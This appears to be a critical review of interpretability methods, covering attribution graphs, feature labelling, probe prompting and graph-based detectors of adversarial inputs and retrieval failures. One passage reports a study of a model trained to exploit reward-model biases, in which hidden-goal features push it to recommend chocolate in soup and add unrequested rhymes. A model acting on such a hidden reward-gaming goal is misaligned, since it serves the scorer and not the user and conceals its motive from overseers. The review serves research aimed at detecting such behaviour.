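Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. Features involved in addition can be checked more strictly by running the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing which sums activate the feature. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels based on text alone. For example, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the example passages, when it was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

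Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts that the feature will be active for 32 + 43. The wrong label also leaves out a step, since it suggests the model already has the last digit of the answer when it has only matched the two inputs. Labels for refusal features probably have similar errors, and no one can run every possible harmful request to find them.

Interventions don't always expose a bad explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude's answer to 36 + 59 changed from 95 to 98. One possible explanation is that Claude added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But then suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91. The first experiment alone would have seemed to confirm the explanation.

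Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a label to fit a result. Labels can still be too broad. For example, in their graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas. The difference hardly matters for that prompt but could for another.

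### Groups and paths

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand lets them include a feature that plays the right role on one prompt even if it usually plays a different one. Their "Michael Jordan" group, for instance, contains a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, which the simplified diagram doesn't show.

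Intervening on a group of features doesn't test each feature's label. If one of five features causes the entire effect, suppressing all five will have the expected result even if the other four are mislabeled.

The simplified diagrams also show only some of the paths. They leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem. These omissions make the diagrams easier to read, but they are also why Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the diagrams were sufficient to produce the answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the answer the diagrams explain.

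Showing only one path can also seem to answer a question that the full graph leaves open. The Dallas graph contains both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Depending on which path a diagram shows, Claude appears either to work out the state or to have memorised the association.

Lindsey and colleagues found a harder case in a model that another team had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours chocolate in recipes. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph has a path to this answer from features for reward model biases, but ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, contributed more. A researcher looking for a hidden goal would naturally pick out the path from the bias features.

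The weaker path still mattered, because pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". But pushing them below zero is a larger intervention than removing their contribution, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have said "chocolate" without them.

### From one prompt to others

Because of feature splitting, a feature that seems to mean "say during" on one prompt may be inactive on another prompt that Claude also completes with "during". Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve such prompts and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them.

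General features can also have gaps. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so the general feature might represent "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Testing the label "U.S. cities" on Chicago and Dallas would not reveal the gap. Even with perfect labels, the circuit can change with the prompt's wording, as Franco and colleagues found for the indirect object task.

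Checking a feature on many new prompts helps, but the results still need interpreting. In the model with the hidden goal, Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature for reward model biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. They conclude that the biases have become part of the assistant character the model plays.

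The interventions support the interpretation that these features represent bias, although a feature that is active in every dialogue could simply represent that the text is a dialogue. In one dialogue, the model had shown one of the biased behaviours by adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the same features left unbiased answers unchanged.

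### Two studies of GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a sparse autoencoder at every layer, ablates every feature one at a time, and records how the features in the next layer change. The graph keeps only the largest effects. Its arrows are measured without gradients or frozen constants, but finding them takes a separate run for each feature.

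For the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small completes with a closing parenthesis, this produced four chains of features. One seemed to be about parentheses, one about acronyms and two about words that start with C. The author tested each label by ablating the chain on a new prompt, and compared the effect with that of ablating an arbitrary feature in each of the same layers. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

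| Chain | New prompt | Top token | Probability | Change, chain ablated | Change, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |
| C-words, first chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
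| C-words, second chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |

The first two labels pass well. For the C-words, ablating the arbitrary features damaged the top token just as much. The label of the first C-word chain has some other support, since ablating that chain made full stops and commas more likely than a completion of the word. Ablating the second chain raised the probability of "rain", which would make "Crain", by 5.2 points. Ablating a chain that promotes words starting with C should not have this effect, so the second chain's label is doubtful.

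The chains also failed a test of sufficiency. Ablating every feature outside them made the output meaningless, so the author concludes that the strongest version of the claim, that these chains are the circuit, must be false. Ablating the chains on random web text, where they should have been irrelevant, had small, apparently random effects.

A follow-up project used gradients to build similar graphs much faster, with autoencoders on the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. For each of five predictions, the project labelled the feature with the largest score by the tokens that feature promoted on that run.

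| Prompt | Top next token | Probability | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" | 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" | 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" | 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" | 6% | "Question" |
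| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" | 9% | Computer code |

Only the features for the parenthesis and "question" clearly matched the prediction. Tracing the graph one step further back didn't make the prediction clearer. The strongest causes of these two features were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Some features appeared in both lists. The researchers argue that if the last step in a graph doesn't explain the output, the steps before it can't either.

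This is too strict a standard for a single feature. A feature for the surnames of Michaels rules out many options, and another feature for basketball could narrow the rest to one. The top feature may also contribute only a small part of the logit, and five prompts is a small sample. The causes further back are a more serious problem, because features that appear for unrelated predictions can't explain what is specific to either prediction.

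The researchers conclude that graphs need features that span several layers, like those in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. They did not test such features on the same prompts, so the problem could also come from the gradients, the labels or the quality of the autoencoders.

### Labelling features with probe prompts

Interpreting one graph by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours, according to an estimate that Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, cites as the reason for automating the work. The method starts with the most influential features in an attribution graph of Gemma 2 2B. A language model suggests concepts that might be involved, such as Dallas or Texas, and writes short prompts about them, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The program then measures each feature on every probe and assigns it a type using fixed rules:

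- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes gets that word as its label.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that mainly peaks on function words such as "is" gets a label like "Say (Austin)", based on the nearest content word.
- A feature whose activation is spread across the sentence gets a label like "(capital) related".

Features with the same type and name form a group. The rules are easy to inspect and correct, but they depend on a list of English function words. They produced no valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit".

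Birardi first evaluated the method on five prompts. The reduced graphs had an average completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs, and a replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70. As Birardi explains in a LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, these scores depend on which features the graph keeps. They would be almost the same if the features were grouped at random, so they don't test the labels or the groups.

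The paper also compares the groups with clusters based on the similarity of activation vectors. Features in the same group peaked on the same token 42.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the clusters. But the method uses peak tokens to form its groups, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The rules also don't allow "Say" features before layer 7, which partly explains the finding that they occur in later layers.

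A later version of the paper, written with Gonçalo Paulo, tests the labels by intervention. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to the start of "Saint Paul". Across 2,450 such pairs, the new answer appeared in the model's continuation in 31% of cases, or 44% when they changed only the state and capital groups and not the city groups. The best combinations of groups reached 67% for book authors, 34% for company founders and 7% for painters, though choosing the best of several combinations inflates these figures.

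Random features from the same layers served as a control. Retrying the failed pairs at other strengths worked for 287 of 1,681 pairs with the labelled features but only 12 of 2,445 with the random ones. This is good evidence that many of the state and capital labels are right.

Random features were better at suppressing the original answer in three of the four subject areas, so suppressing it is weak evidence that a label is correct.

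Failed interventions can also reveal wrong labels. Birardi and Paulo tried to change a model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus by amplifying features labelled as Oculus the company. The model's most likely next word became "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, so the features apparently represented the product.

### Graphs for detecting adversarial images

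A classifier can also use graphs as data, without anyone interpreting their nodes. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses what it calls inference provenance graphs to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make a model give the wrong answer.

Each node is a neuron or, in layers that process images, a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image. The graph includes only nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold, and records each activation's average value, its length as a vector and its number of inactive entries. Edges follow the network's connections and carry its learned weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's information with that of its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph as ordinary or adversarial.

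Ben Hmida and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with six kinds of attack. With 1,600 training graphs and 400 test graphs per attack, accuracy ranged from 96.75% to 99%. When they trained on attacks that use the model's internals and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse, accuracy ranged from 96.67% to 100%. This second result is better evidence that the detector generalises, although, judging by the percentages, each test may have used as few as 60 graphs. The method also detected every attack on two malware classifiers, each tested with one kind of attack.

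The only baseline is CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector. The table lists the detection rates of NeuroTrace and CIGA for each attack, starting with the attack where NeuroTrace improves most on CIGA.

| Attack | CIGA | NeuroTrace |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 90.01% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 90.09% | 99.75% |
| SPSA | 93.56% | 98.89% |
| Square | 94.16% | 98.61% |
| SIT | 95.62% | 98.33% |
| FGSM | 99.49% | 99.75% |

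NeuroTrace has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on adversarial examples, while CIGA learns only what ordinary inputs look like and flags anything unusual. The attacks were also strong and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. A detector that used only the image, or only one layer's activations, might have done well too, but Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test attackers who try to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

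Each image graph took 16 to 21 seconds to build, so the method currently suits later investigation better than screening inputs as they arrive.

### Graphs of failed retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model often answers wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in attribution graphs of Llama 3 8B. They calculated contributions between transcoder features with attention frozen, then summed them by token, so each edge shows how much one token contributed to another.

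Guo and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each of three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central token. The researchers describe this as deeper and better integrated reasoning.

Text length could produce some of these differences. The density of a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges is

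$$\frac{E}{V(V-1)} .$$

A graph with 20 nodes and 60 edges has a density of 0.16, while one with 40 nodes and 120 edges has a density of 0.08, even though the average node has six connections in both. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so right and wrong answers may differ in length. Comparing answers of equal length would test this.

Guo and colleagues then trained a graph transformer, a classifier that combines information from neighbouring and distant nodes, to predict whether an answer was correct. They used half of the graphs for training and validation and the other half for testing. On average, the classifier was 11.53% more accurate than Llama was when asked whether its own answer was right. But the classifier had learned from hundreds of labelled examples, and Llama had no training for this task. A simple classifier trained on the same examples, using answer length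 or the activations of one layer, would have been a fairer baseline.

### Why good detection doesn't test the arrows

A classifier can separate two groups of graphs using a difference that doesn't involve true causes. For example, a graph could join two neurons whenever both have activations above 1, whether or not they are connected. If adversarial images raise many activations, their graphs will have more edges, and a classifier could detect the images perfectly even if every edge is false.

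Guo and colleagues summarise their graphs with six measures. Four of them are the length of the longest path, the average number of connections, the density, and the share of three-node groups with no connections. Reversing every arrow would leave all four unchanged, so they can't show whether the arrows point from cause to effect.

In *NeuroTrace*, the edge weights are the same for every input, so they don't measure contributions on a particular run. The average image graph also has 2,330 nodes for each of the three attacks with published sizes, and its edge count varies by less than 0.2% across them. The detector may therefore get most of its information from the activations stored at the nodes. Retraining it without edges, or with shuffled edges, would show whether the edges help. Ben Hmida and colleagues list separating the effects of nodes and edges as future work.

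Even if the edges improved detection, they could be symptoms of the failure rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues come closer to testing this with an intervention. In their graphs of wrong answers, the question's tokens contributed less to each other and more to parts of the answer taken from the documents. In early layers, they therefore strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated answer. On 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

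This is evidence that changing attention can prevent some errors. However, Guo and colleagues chose the changes by analyzing the same set of questions they tested them on, and they did not compare them with other changes of similar size. The improvement also doesn't confirm individual edges, because the intervention rescaled attention between whole regions of text. To test an edge, they would have to change the activations at one token and check whether the token at the other end responded as the graph predicts.
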